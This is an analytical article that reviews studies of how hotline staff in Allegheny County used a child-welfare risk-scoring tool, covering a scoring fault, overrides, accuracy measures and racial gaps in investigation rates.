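From the tool's launch in August 2016 until early 2019, a software fault often caused it to show hotline staff the wrong score. It would be unethical to give screeners false scores about real children as an experiment, but the fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare families with the same displayed score but different correct scores. Staff who simply followed the tool would have treated these families alike, but the researchers found that staff treated them very differently.

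### How the scores went wrong

To calculate a score, the software looked up each person's history in the county's live databases. Some of these searches wrongly returned zero, so the model could receive a count of zero for a mother with four earlier referrals. The researchers call the score that staff saw the "shown" score. The "assessed" score is the one the model produced later from corrected data. Even with the right inputs, the model's prediction about the family could still be wrong.

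A missing history usually lowers a score, though it can raise one if the missing fact counted in the family's favor. The two scores could also differ if staff learned more about a case and named a different person as the alleged perpetrator, because the later calculation used the new roles.

Accounts differ on how long the fault lasted. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it occurred in the tool's first year. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, write that it lasted until February 2019 and that screeners were unaware of it. The later date is more likely, because Cheng and Chouldechova's data include wrong scores up to July 2018.

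The 2020 study compares decisions before and after the launch, in referrals where staff had both a score and a choice. The sample was 11,802 referrals and 27,575 child-referrals. (Those totals probably describe the period after the launch alone. In a 2022 reanalysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues counted 12,680 referrals before the launch and 10,946 after it.)

According to the reanalysis, the score shown after the launch was too low in 53 percent of referrals, too high in 24 percent and correct in 22 percent. Most errors were small, and only about 10 percent of cases were off by more than five points. But even a small error could lower a family's score below 18 and remove the "mandatory" label.

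| Referrals after the launch | Label shown | Label not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed score called for the label | 891 | 1,958 |
| Assessed score did not call for it | 41 | 8,056 |

The county's rule was meant to put the label on about a quarter of these referrals, but the label appeared on fewer than one in ten. More than two-thirds of the referrals that should have had the label were missing it.

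### What changed after the launch

The overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45 percent, which the researchers attribute to the limited number of investigations the county could carry out. Among referrals whose assessed score qualified them for the mandatory label, however, the rate rose from 58 to 71 percent, with a sharp jump in the month of the launch. Because the overall rate held steady, staff must have screened in a smaller share of the other referrals. If a quarter of referrals qualified for the label in both periods, the rate for the rest fell by four or five percentage points.

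The reanalysis found the same shift, but the researchers don't explain why its rates are so much higher than their earlier ones. The rate rose from 65 to 77 percent for referrals that qualified for the label and fell from 61 to 49 percent for the rest, while the overall rate fell from 63 to 57 percent. Cheng and Chouldechova's average of 42 percent for December 2016 to December 2019 is closer to the 2020 figure.

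De-Arteaga and colleagues took the shift as evidence against "algorithm aversion", the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. To test whether the shift was part of an older trend, they compared 2015 with the first seven months of 2016 in the reanalysis and found similar screen-in rates at each score. The shift also appeared among only the screeners who had handled at least 500 cases both before and after the launch, so a change of staff doesn't explain it.

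They attributed the jump to the tool partly because they saw no change in the county's policies at the time. But the county changed its field-screen rules that same month, adding one for families with repeated referrals and no investigation. Those families tend to have high scores, and a field screen can lead to an investigation. Some of the rise could therefore have happened even if screeners had seen no scores.

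The missing labels are another reason for doubt. Staff investigated 66 percent of the referrals that showed the label, but 71 percent of all those that should have had it. They must therefore have investigated a higher share of the referrals missing the label, about 73 percent if the later counts apply to the earlier sample. The label can't have prompted those investigations, because staff didn't see it.

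De-Arteaga and colleagues call this result surprising and suggest two explanations. The scores shown for most of these families were still fairly high, and working with the tool may have made screeners pay more attention to family history in general. The fault may also have affected riskier families more, in which case the label might have pushed their rate even higher. Either way, most of the rise from 58 to 71 percent can't be a direct effect of the label.

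### Same number, different decisions

Among referrals with shown scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the others. Suppose the invented six-year-old's mother has several earlier referrals that the software read as zero, so the household scored 13 when it should have scored 18. His family would have been about twice as likely to be investigated as a family with a correct score of 13.

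Overall, staff decisions followed the assessed score, which staff had never seen, more closely than the shown one. For example, staff investigated around 30 percent of the referrals with the lowest shown scores, but very few of those with the lowest assessed scores.

Staff investigated about the same share of families who should have had the mandatory label, whatever score the tool showed. Even when the removal score shown was more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to investigate as they were for a family with the label.

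This is evidence against "automation bias", which means following a tool despite information that it is wrong. Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error:

- an error of omission, such as closing a referral because a low score hid a serious history;
- an error of commission, such as investigating a family because of a score that was too high.

There is strong evidence that staff avoided errors of omission (not investigating a family because its score was wrongly low), but much weaker evidence that they avoided errors of commission (investigating a family because its score was wrongly high). Except at the top of the scale, staff treated families whose scores were too high much like families whose scores were correct.

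De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that staff investigated 66 percent of referrals with the mandatory label but only 57 percent of those that had it by mistake. They conclude that staff were more likely to override a label when it was wrong. But the reanalysis included only 41 mistaken labels, so the true investigation rate for those referrals could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 72 percent, a range that includes 66 percent.

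To see whether a mistaken label led to investigations, we need to compare these families with similar families who had no label, rather than with other labeled referrals. In the reanalysis, which makes this comparison, the odds of an investigation were about two and a half times as high with the mistaken label. The result narrowly missed the strict threshold for statistical significance that the team had set. Investigators were also less likely to find that the wrongly labeled families needed services. The researchers now describe a slight tendency toward automation bias when the label appeared, which seems a fairer reading than the one in their first paper.

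Staff might correct low scores better than high ones because the records make it easier to see that a score is too low. If the software misses four earlier referrals, a screener can find them in ClientView and see that the family's history is worse than the score suggests. If a score is too high because the software missed something reassuring, the records may contain nothing that stands out. Cheng and Chouldechova offer another possibility, that staff would rather investigate a family unnecessarily than miss a child in danger.

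### Was it independent judgment?

The county's summary cites the study as showing that screeners "did not blindly follow the algorithm". That conclusion is sound for scores that were too low. It is harder to say how much the displayed score influenced staff, because they could reach the same answer as the corrected model in several ways without doubting the tool.

The most obvious reason screeners could compensate for wrong scores is that they could still look up the correct records, because the fault affected the data going into the model but not the databases they searched themselves. Many had also learned the job before there was a score, so they were used to reading a family's history and judging it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts probably helped. The result is good evidence that people with access to the original records can make up for a faulty summary of them, but it would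 be risky to expect the same from staff who see only the summary.

Sources disagree about whether screeners made their recommendation before or after seeing the score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that screeners under Version 1 made their recommendation first, then ran the tool and passed the report to a supervisor. Cheng and Chouldechova and the county's commissioned evaluators describe the recommendation as coming after the score. If screeners usually decided first, many never had to resist a wrong score, and the supervisor would have been the one who saw the recommendation and the score together.

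An experiment would also require the errors to be random, and they were far from it. Zeros distorted scores most for families with long histories, because families without a history had little data to lose. The researchers trained two models to predict the size of the error from the facts of each case, and both did substantially better than guessing. So a family whose score appeared as a 13 instead of an 18 probably differed from a family with a correct 13 in ways that staff could see, and may also have differed from a family with a correct 18. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so they couldn't check how staff had treated similar families before the launch.

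The later recalculation could have added to the pattern. Investigators learn more about a family than screeners do, so the recorded roles may have changed more often after an investigation. If those changes tended to raise the assessed score, some families' original scores would look too low partly *because* staff had investigated them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think role changes had little effect on the scores, and they are probably right that the zeros mattered far more. But they don't report results with the zeros corrected and the original roles kept.

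### Did the investigations find families who needed help?

Agreement with the assessed score doesn't prove that a decision was right, because the score didn't include what the caller said. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore looked at whether caseworkers decided, after the investigation, that the family should be "accepted for service", meaning the county opens a case and offers help.

| Investigated referrals | Before the launch | After the launch |
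|---|---|---|
| Accepted for service | 18% | 21% |
| Connected to an existing case | 19% | 23% |
| Not accepted | 63% | 56% |

Among investigated families whose displayed score was 11 to 15, the county accepted more than half of those whose score was too low for services, but only 15 percent of the others. The first figure probably includes families connected to an existing case, as the equivalent chart in the reanalysis does. Investigators never saw the score, so the error couldn't have influenced them directly. The difference in acceptance rates is the best evidence that staff were right to investigate so many of the families whose score was too low.

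The same agency also decides whether to accept a family after an investigation. Investigators can read the screener's notes on a family's history, and a family with an earlier case is more likely to have a case to reconnect to. If screeners and investigators both give a lot of weight to history, their decisions will match each other and the corrected model's scores, whether or not the child is in danger. The acceptance rates also cover only families that staff investigated, so they can't show how many children needed help in the families that staff agreed were low risk and didn't investigate.

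### Race and the wrong scores

The fault inflated scores more often for white children than for Black children. Cheng and Chouldechova found that, at the same shown score, staff investigated referrals about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than those about white children. The difference shrank to 0.2 points after they accounted for whether each score was too high, too low or correct. Most of the difference therefore came from the fault, although the shown scores alone would have made staff seem harder on Black families.

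In their 2020 study, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the launch, the screen-in rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among referrals that should have had the mandatory label, the rate rose for both groups, slightly more for white children, and had no clear link to neighborhood poverty. In the reanalysis, the gap in screen-in rates between referrals with and without a Black child was nine percentage points both before and after the launch. It would have been 15 points if the county had investigated the same number of referrals but chosen them only by the score screeners saw.

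### Newer staff and newer rules

De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether screeners hired after the launch would do as well, but did not compare staff by experience. Cheng and Chouldechova made this comparison using referrals from December 2016 onward. They counted 11 senior screeners who had worked with and without the tool, 16 junior screeners who started after the launch, and 49 temporary or occasional staff.

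All three groups corrected low scores about equally well. Among referrals without the mandatory label, a referral whose score was too low was 14 percentage points more likely to be investigated than a similar one with a correct score if a senior screener handled it, and 15 points more likely if a junior screener did. So screeners don't seem to have needed experience of working without the tool to correct low scores. But the junior screeners worked alongside colleagues who had that experience, and later recruits may not.

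Junior screeners followed the shown score slightly more closely. Each extra point was associated with a 1.1 percentage point rise in the chance of an investigation, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners. But senior screeners investigated more families at every score, and this difference was larger. At a shown score of 13, they were about six percentage points more likely than junior screeners to investigate otherwise similar referrals. Among senior screeners, a rise that large was associated with seven or eight extra points on the scale. Supervisors sometimes gave harder cases to experienced staff, which may explain part of the gap. Apart from that, which screener took the call could affect a family's chance of being investigated more than a fairly large error in its score.

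Both tests of the fault cover only the period before the county introduced its high-risk and low-risk protocols in late 2018. Under Version 1, a wrongly low score could at most remove the mandatory label. Under the low-risk protocol, the same kind of error can make "screen out" the default, so staff have to notice the error and override the software.

Staff seem to have followed the scores more closely after the fault was gone. Among referrals with similar allegations and families, each extra point on the score was associated with a 1.9 percentage point higher chance of an investigation between February and December 2019, compared with 0.6 points while the fault was active. Correct scores would produce some of this difference by themselves, because they reflect the same records that staff read. But Version 2 and the new defaults had also been introduced, and Cheng and Chouldechova's figures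 can't separate these causes.

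## When do screeners and supervisors overrule the tool?

Staff also went against scores that were correct. Under Version 1, supervisors could close a referral labeled "mandatory", and staff could disagree with any other score without a formal override. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 11,157 referrals from the tool's first period of use and found that supervisors had overridden nearly one in four mandatory screen-ins, at rates that varied by supervisor. Other counts from Version 1 differ.

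| Source | What it counts | Share closed |
|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | Mandatory screen-ins | Nearly 25% |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) | Referrals that showed the label, where staff had a choice | 34% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Children whose corrected score called for the label | 21% |

The 34 percent is probably the best estimate of how often supervisors overrode a label they could see. It leaves out families with open investigations, where staff had nothing to decide. If the one-in-four figure includes such families, it understates how often supervisors used their discretion. The 21 percent includes children whose label never appeared because of the scoring fault. The share of Black and white children whom staff had investigated fell from about 58 to 47 percent when the county later gave the researchers better data, so the 21 percent is probably also too low.

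The label still seems to have influenced decisions. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the share of referrals closed by staff dropped sharply at a score of 18. Predicted risk changes little at that score, so the label probably explains most of the drop. Staff investigated more than a quarter of referrals even at the lowest scores.

Staff decisions followed the screeners' own ratings of risk and safety more closely than they followed the score, according to Allegheny County DHS's 2024 summary of the same study. This is not very surprising, because the screener who rates a referral also makes the recommendation. The ratings also take account of what the caller said, which Version 1 did not use.

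The county writes in the same summary that supervisors "regularly" override the later high-risk and low-risk defaults, but it gives no rate for either. A combined rate would not be much use, because overriding the high-risk default spares a family an investigation, while overriding the low-risk default starts one.

### What staff know about a family

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of why staff disagree with the tool. The researchers visited the hotline in July 2021, when Version 2 was in use, interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors, and watched most of them work. They saw 32 calls, 7 of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in a total of an hour and a half, or about six minutes each. These are far too few cases to estimate how often staff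 override the tool, but they show how staff reason.

Screeners and supervisors said they decide mainly on the details of the allegation and the situation behind it. In one case, a high score seemed to come mostly from the records of a child's father, who had been wrongly included. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the score. In another, the score was low but the caller was worried about a relative visiting the child. The model had no information about the visit, and staff decided to investigate. Screeners also discounted high scores when they thought separated parents were reporting each other out of spite.

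Cheng and colleagues, who drew on the same visits, describe several more cases:

- A mother was allegedly not giving her daughter prescribed psychiatric medicine. The software showed the low-risk label, but the screener wanted an investigation because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar report before.
- A friend reported a single mother of four for drug use and neglect. The score was 11. The screener recommended an investigation because of the drugs, the children's ages, a recent truancy report and concerns about their teeth, and said that one or two of these alone would not have been enough.
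- A judge told the county to look into the family of a child who was already in custody. The score was 20. The screener wanted to close the referral because an investigation would do nothing for a child who was locked up, which is a good reason only if there were no other children at home.

Version 2's inputs included the broad type of each allegation, but not details like these. Staff could also judge whether an old fact still mattered. One worker told the researchers that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

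These cases are a good argument for discretion, but staff chose many of them to explain their own decisions, and the studies don't follow the families to see whether those decisions were right. Some objections to the tool were out of date. One screener complained that the tool's score would not reflect an allegation even if a father had killed the mother in front of the children, which was true only of Version 1.

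Another screener thought that a family on welfare would score higher than a similar family with private insurance, because people with private insurance go to private therapists. The screener was partly right, because Version 2 still used public behavioral health records, but it no longer used benefits records. Even under Version 1, according to the county, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families. Staff who adjust for a bias they think the tool has may therefore adjust in the wrong direction.

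### What staff know about the tool

Kawakami and colleagues found that most of the staff knew very little about how the tool worked or what data it used, even after years of using it. One screener asked the interviewer to explain it. The county had told staff little about the model because it feared they would alter the information they entered to get the score they wanted.

Staff therefore tried to work out for themselves how the tool scored families. Screeners used to bet on what a score would be, and staff discussed surprising scores with colleagues. Some calculated a score without a relative, then recalculated it with the relative included. Staff became fairly good at predicting scores but were still often surprised. By April 2024, the county was planning a training module for new staff on the science behind the tool.

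In surveys that Hornby Zeller Associates ran soon after the launch, screeners had seemed much more confident. In early 2017, 17 of 18 screeners said they understood what the score was predicting, and 16 said they understood the data behind it. Some of those screeners may have left by 2021, and it is easier to agree that you understand a tool than to explain it to someone watching you work.

The evaluators also asked how often screeners used the tool to inform their recommendations, apart from mandatory referrals.

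| Answer | September 2016 | Early 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 3 | 2 |
| Usually | 4 | 5 |
| Sometimes | 4 | 6 |
| Rarely | 4 | 4 |
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 18 |

Three screeners who did not use the score said they had made up their minds before running the tool. Half of the 18 screeners in the second survey were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately, and 15 said that it at least occasionally gave a score that seemed wrong. Some of those scores were wrong, because the survey took place while the scoring fault was active. When a score looked wrong, nine screeners told a supervisor and three went back to the records. With only 18 screeners, one person changing an answer would move a percentage by about six points.

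Eleven of the 18 screeners said they rarely or never searched the family's history in ClientView again after seeing a high score, mostly because they had already searched it. These screeners weighed the score against what they had found.

Staff may follow the tool without trusting it. According to the county's account of Kawakami and colleagues' interviews, some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. One screener told Cheng and colleagues that staff "absolutely have to" screen in high-risk referrals, but that was not the rule. Medium scores had less influence. Five screeners and a supervisor did not know what these scores meant or did not find them useful, much like the caseworkers whose discussions Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues studied.

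### Changing the score instead of overruling it

A screener can also affect the score before anyone decides whether to override it. She checks the names against official records, adds other relevant people in the household, chooses the type of allegation, and then runs the tool.

Suppose the teacher who reported the hungry six-year-old mentions that his mother's boyfriend stays with them some nights. If the screener lists the boyfriend, his jail record and earlier referrals might raise the household's score from 13 to 18, and closing the referral would then require an override. If the screener decides he doesn't live there and leaves him off, the score stays at 13 and the supervisor can close the referral without an override. Even an honest judgment about who belongs to the household could therefore determine whether the family is investigated.

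Override rates don't capture a screener's decisions about whom to list. A screener who thinks a relative is irrelevant can list him and ask the supervisor to override the score, or leave him off so that no override is needed. The county's statistics would count the first choice as disagreement with the tool, while the second would look like agreement.

Kawakami and colleagues describe staff rerunning scores to learn how the tool works, not to get a particular result. They say staff can change little without making the referral less complete or accurate. The type of allegation is one of the few inputs that depends on a screener's interpretation. One screener wanted a proper way to remove facts and see what the score would be without them. This would let staff test whether an irrelevant record caused a high score without changing the original referral.

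### What would have happened if staff had always followed the tool?

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with those of an imaginary hotline that investigated every referral with a score of 15 or more and closed the rest. They chose 15 because scores from 15 up were labelled "high" in Version 1 and because this cut-off led to roughly as many investigations as staff had opened. They used 51,750 child-referrals from August 2016 to May 2018, all under Version 1. They excluded CPS referrals and tried to exclude families with open or recently completed cases. They used corrected scores to test the tool as designed.

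The imaginary hotline would have investigated 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in staff's actual decisions was 9 points, which is 55 percent smaller. The paper says that staff reduced the gap by "11%", but a footnote makes clear that this means percentage points.

In April 2022, the county told the researchers that some of the identification numbers they had used were wrong and recommended a better way to exclude families with open cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with new data in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper.

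| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data: tool alone | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Original data: staff using the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| New data: tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| New data: staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| New data: staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The main result survived. Staff decisions had a gap 10.8 points smaller than the tool alone would have produced, a relative difference of 60 percent. But staff had almost the same gap before the launch, so they may simply have gone on deciding much as they had before. (This is compatible with the finding by Rittenhouse and colleagues that the tool narrowed racial gaps, because they compare the hotline with and without the tool, not staff with an automatic rule.)

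The size of the difference depends on the imaginary rule. The researchers tried cut-offs between 10 and 20 in the original data. The tool's racial gap was larger than the staff's at every cut-off, and 15 produced the second-largest gap. In the new data, a cut-off of 15 also no longer matches the number of investigations. The tool alone would have investigated about 59 percent of Black and white children, while staff investigated 47 percent. De-Arteaga and colleagues held the number of investigations constant and also found a larger gap for the tool, at 15 points compared with 9 for staff.

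The county's leaders say they never use the tool to fully automate decisions, though some critics worry that this could change. The simulation is useful as a test of what human discretion adds, not as a prediction of the county's plans.

### Did staff override the tool in favor of Black families?

Several screeners thought they were correcting racial bias. Five said they considered race because callers report Black families more readily, and one said many reports about African Americans were "bogus". Others said they paid no attention to race, and a supervisor called the smaller racial gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

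Cheng and colleagues explain the smaller gap by comparing how often staff reversed the imaginary hotline's decisions. They write that, among children whom the tool would have investigated, staff closed the referrals of more Black children than white children, 22.3 percent against 17.6. But those are percentages of *all* the Black or white children in the data. The tool would have investigated many more of the Black children, so staff had more of those decisions to reverse. The comparison changes when the reversals are divided by the number of children for whom the tool would have made each decision.

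| Decisions that staff reversed | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Tool would investigate, staff closed | 31% | 35% |
| Tool would close, staff investigated | 45% | 40% |

(These figures use the original data. The paper's text also says that staff investigated 29.5 percent of white children against the tool's recommendation, but its table of totals implies 19.5 percent.)

Among children for whom the tool would have made the same decision, staff were slightly more likely to investigate Black children than white children. This may be partly because Black children in the high group tended to have higher scores than white children in that group. Either way, the figures don't show staff making special allowances for Black families.

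The gap shrank mainly because staff reversed so many decisions of both kinds, about 36 percent in all. Reversing decisions pulls two unequal rates towards each other, even if nobody considers race. If a lottery reversed a share *q* of the tool's decisions, the new gap would be:

new gap = old gap × (1 − 2q)

With a gap of 20 points and *q* at 0.36, the new gap would be 5.6 points, smaller than the 9 points that staff produced. Arbitrary decisions would therefore have reduced the racial gap more than staff did, so a smaller gap isn't by itself evidence of good judgment. It isn't necessarily evidence of greater fairness either, because Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell how much of the tool's gap reflected real differences in children's need for protection.

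### Correction or inconsistency?

Staff who override the tool may be using information that the model lacks. The clearest example is the supervisor who discounts the records of a jailed father who has no contact with his child. But overrides, even those by the same supervisor, may also bring back the inconsistency that the county built the tool to reduce. Override rates differed between supervisors, and Cheng and Chouldechova found that senior screeners investigated more families than junior screeners did with similar referrals.

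To measure accuracy, Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and closing a referral as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the tool alone was correct for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent. In the new data, the tool was correct for 48.4 percent and staff for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

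The original paper also suggests that staff discretion improved accuracy for children who qualified for the mandatory label. Investigating all of them would have been correct for 32.1 percent, while the staff's actual decisions were correct for 37.5 percent. But most of these children were neither removed nor reported again, so closing almost any group of their referrals would have raised the percentage of correct decisions.

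By the paper's figures, 321 of every 1,000 of these children had one of the two outcomes, and staff closed the referrals of 210. If staff had picked the 210 at random, about 396 of the 1,000 decisions would have been correct, but only 375 were. This implies that about 78 of the 210 children whose referrals staff closed had one of the outcomes, or 37 percent, compared with 31 percent of the children whom staff investigated. By this measure, staff did slightly worse than chance at picking which high-scoring referrals to close.

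That result deserves limited weight because it comes from the original data, and because closing a referral can itself lead to another call, since nobody has dealt with the problem. Screeners were also trying to judge a child's immediate safety, so they asked callers whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds and whether anyone left them alone. One screener told the researchers that the risk of removal within two years, which the tool predicts, had very little to do with immediate safety. A decision to close a referral could therefore be right about a child's immediate safety even if a court removed the child 18 months later.

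Giving the same referrals to several supervisors separately would provide better evidence. If they overrode the tool on the same families for the same reasons, they would probably be drawing on real information. If they disagreed about which families to investigate, at least some of the overrides would depend on who was on duty. The county could also check the written reasons for past overrides, such as whether a father was in jail when a supervisor said he was.

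Researchers could also test whether overrides were right by comparing supervisors who receive similar referrals but override the tool at different rates. Suppose one closes 15 percent of high-risk referrals and another closes 40 percent. If children in the second supervisor's referrals had no more serious injuries afterwards, the extra overrides probably spared families an investigation without putting children at greater risk. Serious injuries are rare, so the comparison would require several years of data. A randomized trial such as *Better Together?* can show how access to a score changes decisions, but researchers would still need to follow the families to find out which overrides were right.

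In April 2024, the county said it planned to give screeners tailored feedback on overrides that "may either improve or weaken performance". The value of this feedback will depend on how the county measures performance. If it uses later removals, it will judge staff by the outcome the model was built to predict, and may teach them to follow the model even when they have relevant information it doesn't use. The county could instead use the findings of investigations, but only for overrides that lead to an investigation, because there are no findings when a supervisor closes a high-risk referral.

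## Did the tool change which families were investigated?

Supervisors could close high-scoring referrals and investigate low-scoring ones, and they often did both. To measure the tool's effect, we need to know what staff would have done with the same calls without a score. Allegheny County never withheld scores at random, so most of the evidence is a comparison of the hotline before and after August 2016. The randomized evidence comes from Colorado.

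| Study | Without the tool | With the tool | Other comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) | About 31,000 children, January 2015 to July 2016 | About 34,000 children, December 2016 to May 2018 | The trend before the launch |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) | About 31,000 children, same months | About 20,000 children, from late October 2019 | CPS referrals |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) | GPS referrals from January 2010 to the launch | GPS referrals from the launch to September 2019 | CPS referrals, for removals only |
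| *Better Together?* | About half of 4,681 children in a Colorado county | The other half | Random assignment |

The county commissioned the first two studies from Stanford University. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the county awarded the contract in early 2016, before the tool launched. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who wrote the third study with Rittenhouse, helped build the tool.

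### A shift toward high-scoring families

In the second Stanford evaluation, the two-point rise in the rate of GPS investigations came entirely from children under the high-risk protocol. The rate fell in the other four risk groups, including the one labeled "high". If about a quarter of the children were under the protocol, their rate must have risen by at least eight points to raise the overall rate by two.

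Rittenhouse and colleagues used the latest version of the model to score referrals from before and after the launch. They found the same pattern, with the increase mainly at scores of 18 to 20. De-Arteaga and colleagues had already found that investigations shifted toward high-scoring referrals in the tool's first 17 months, while the overall investigation rate stayed near 45 percent. All three studies found this shift using different methods and partly different years, so staff probably did investigate a different mix of families after the launch.

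It is harder to say whether the tool led to more investigations. The first Stanford evaluation used an interrupted time series, which fits a line to the monthly figures and looks for a break at the launch. In simplified form:

rate in month t = a + b × t + c × after + d × after × months since launch

Here "after" is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on, *c* is the jump at the launch, and *d* is the change in the slope. The share of children whom staff investigated was falling by 0.45 percentage points a month before the launch and was flat afterwards. The average share was lower with the tool (46.2 percent, against 48.2), but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince concluded that the tool and the policies around it had halted the decline.

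That conclusion assumes that the rate would have kept falling, by another eight points in 18 months. But the decline followed a change in state law that brought in more calls, and the rate may have been about to level off anyway.

### Did the investigations find more families who needed help?

The first evaluation counted an investigation as accurate if the county then opened or reopened a case, connected the family to an existing case, or received another report about the child within 60 days. The adjusted share of investigations that met this definition rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. The monthly figures rose by ten percentage points at the launch and then fell by about half a point a month, which erased much of the early gain.

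Over the whole period, the gain was about 24 children a month, out of about 1,900 in GPS reports. Almost all of the 24 were white. The accurate share rose from 43.0 to 49.5 percent for white children but did not change for Black children (45.5 and 45.4 percent). The share also didn't change for children under four, although the evaluation's summary lists them among the groups with larger or longer-lasting gains. Decisions to close referrals became slightly less accurate, but the change was not statistically significant.

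In the second evaluation, by contrast, the share of investigated GPS children whose families had a case opened or reconnected fell by 8 percentage points, or 20 percent. Different definitions could explain part of the disagreement, because the second evaluation did not count repeat reports as a success. But De-Arteaga and colleagues did not count repeat reports either, and they also found more case openings in the early period.

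The later dates are a better explanation. Case openings also fell by 18.4 percent among CPS referrals, which the county had to investigate whatever the score. By 2019 or 2020, some wider change that the evaluators could not identify had probably made the county less likely to open a case for any family it investigated.

Removals within 180 days of an investigation followed the same pattern, falling by 2.7 percentage points for GPS referrals and 1.5 points for CPS referrals. In Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, a summary from September 2023, the county treated the larger GPS fall as a sign that the tool might have helped. It added that the CPS fall was not statistically significant, citing a test of averages that were not adjusted for differences between the children. But removals had already been less common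 after CPS referrals, and the adjusted falls were almost identical in proportion, at 33.4 and 33.3 percent, so there is little difference to attribute to the tool.

The results for closed referrals are more encouraging. When staff closed a GPS referral, the chance of another report within 180 days was 1.4 percentage points lower than before the tool, and the chance of a later report that led to an investigation was 2.8 points lower. Staff may have become better at recognizing families they could safely leave alone. The same comparison isn't possible for CPS referrals, because the county investigates them all.

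After investigations, the chance of any new report fell by 1.2 percentage points, but the chance of one that led to another investigation rose by 3.8. The evaluators had written that effective investigations should lead to fewer later ones, but they took the rise as a sign that staff were choosing the right families to investigate. Either interpretation is reasonable, but if both a rise and a fall count as success, the measure is a weak test. The first evaluation also counted a repeat report in the tool's favor when it followed an investigation that led to no further action.

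Rittenhouse and colleagues used a simpler test. They counted a "false negative" when staff closed a referral and a child entered foster care within six months, and a "false positive" when staff investigated and no child entered foster care in that time. The table gives both per 1,000 GPS referrals.

| | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives, white children | 15 | 12 |
| False negatives, Black children | 30 | 27 |
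| False positives, white children | 370 | 356 |
| False positives, Black children | 428 | 412 |

All four fell, and the researchers read this as better decisions for both groups. But false negatives also fall if removals become rarer for everyone. The study's figures for CPS referrals imply that removals within six months fell there by about a quarter for white children and a fifth for Black children. Those falls are as large as the falls in false negatives, or larger. (The study's three-month figures don't show a similar decline in CPS removals, so this doesn't settle the matter.)

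The fall in false positives is stronger evidence. If removals become rarer, false positives should become more common, as they did among CPS referrals, but they became less common among GPS referrals. When the researchers instead defined false positives as investigations that substantiated no allegation, the fall was larger, at 18 percent for both groups.

### Did screeners become more alike?

The county wanted a family's treatment to depend less on which screener answered the phone. The first Stanford evaluation compared 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 referrals both before and after the launch. It found no significant change in how much they differed, though with so few screeners it could have missed one. For accurate investigations, the evaluation's text reports that the differences shrank, but its table shows the standard deviation rising from 2.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

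A larger difference appeared between these 11 regular screeners and the others. Before the launch, each group investigated 48 percent of the children in its referrals. Afterwards, the regular screeners investigated 53 percent and the others 36 percent. This doesn't look like greater consistency, but the tool may not be the cause. Screeners had new responsibility for recommending decisions, and the hotline may have given the two groups different kinds of calls.

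Rittenhouse and colleagues found more consistency in one respect. For each of 29 screeners, they calculated the difference between investigation rates for Black and white families. Before the tool, a few screeners had very large differences, and afterwards the spread was narrower. But the researchers included anyone with at least 20 calls in each period. If a screener's 20 calls involved ten Black and ten white families, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 20 percentage points, so some of the extreme figures may be noise.

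### How much did the racial gap narrow?

Four studies measured the racial gap in investigation rates before and after the launch. Three compared Black and white children, while De-Arteaga and colleagues compared referrals with and without a Black child. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, without adjusting for differences between the families.

| Study | Unit | Before the tool | With the tool |
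|---|---|---|---|
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) | Children | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Referrals | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Referrals | 9 | 9 |
| Stapleton and colleagues | Children | 7.8 | 7.1 |

None of them found a wider gap, but the estimated reduction ranges from nothing to 3.3 points. The largest figure comes from the study with the longest run of data, almost 80,000 GPS referrals. Rittenhouse and colleagues had no unaffected group for investigations, so they compared the changes for the two racial groups:

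change in gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

The Black rate fell by 4.0 percentage points and the white rate by 0.7, so the gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. Among referrals with similar scores and circumstances, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and narrowed by 3.1 points, or 48 percent. The county quotes 46 percent from the 2023 version of the study.

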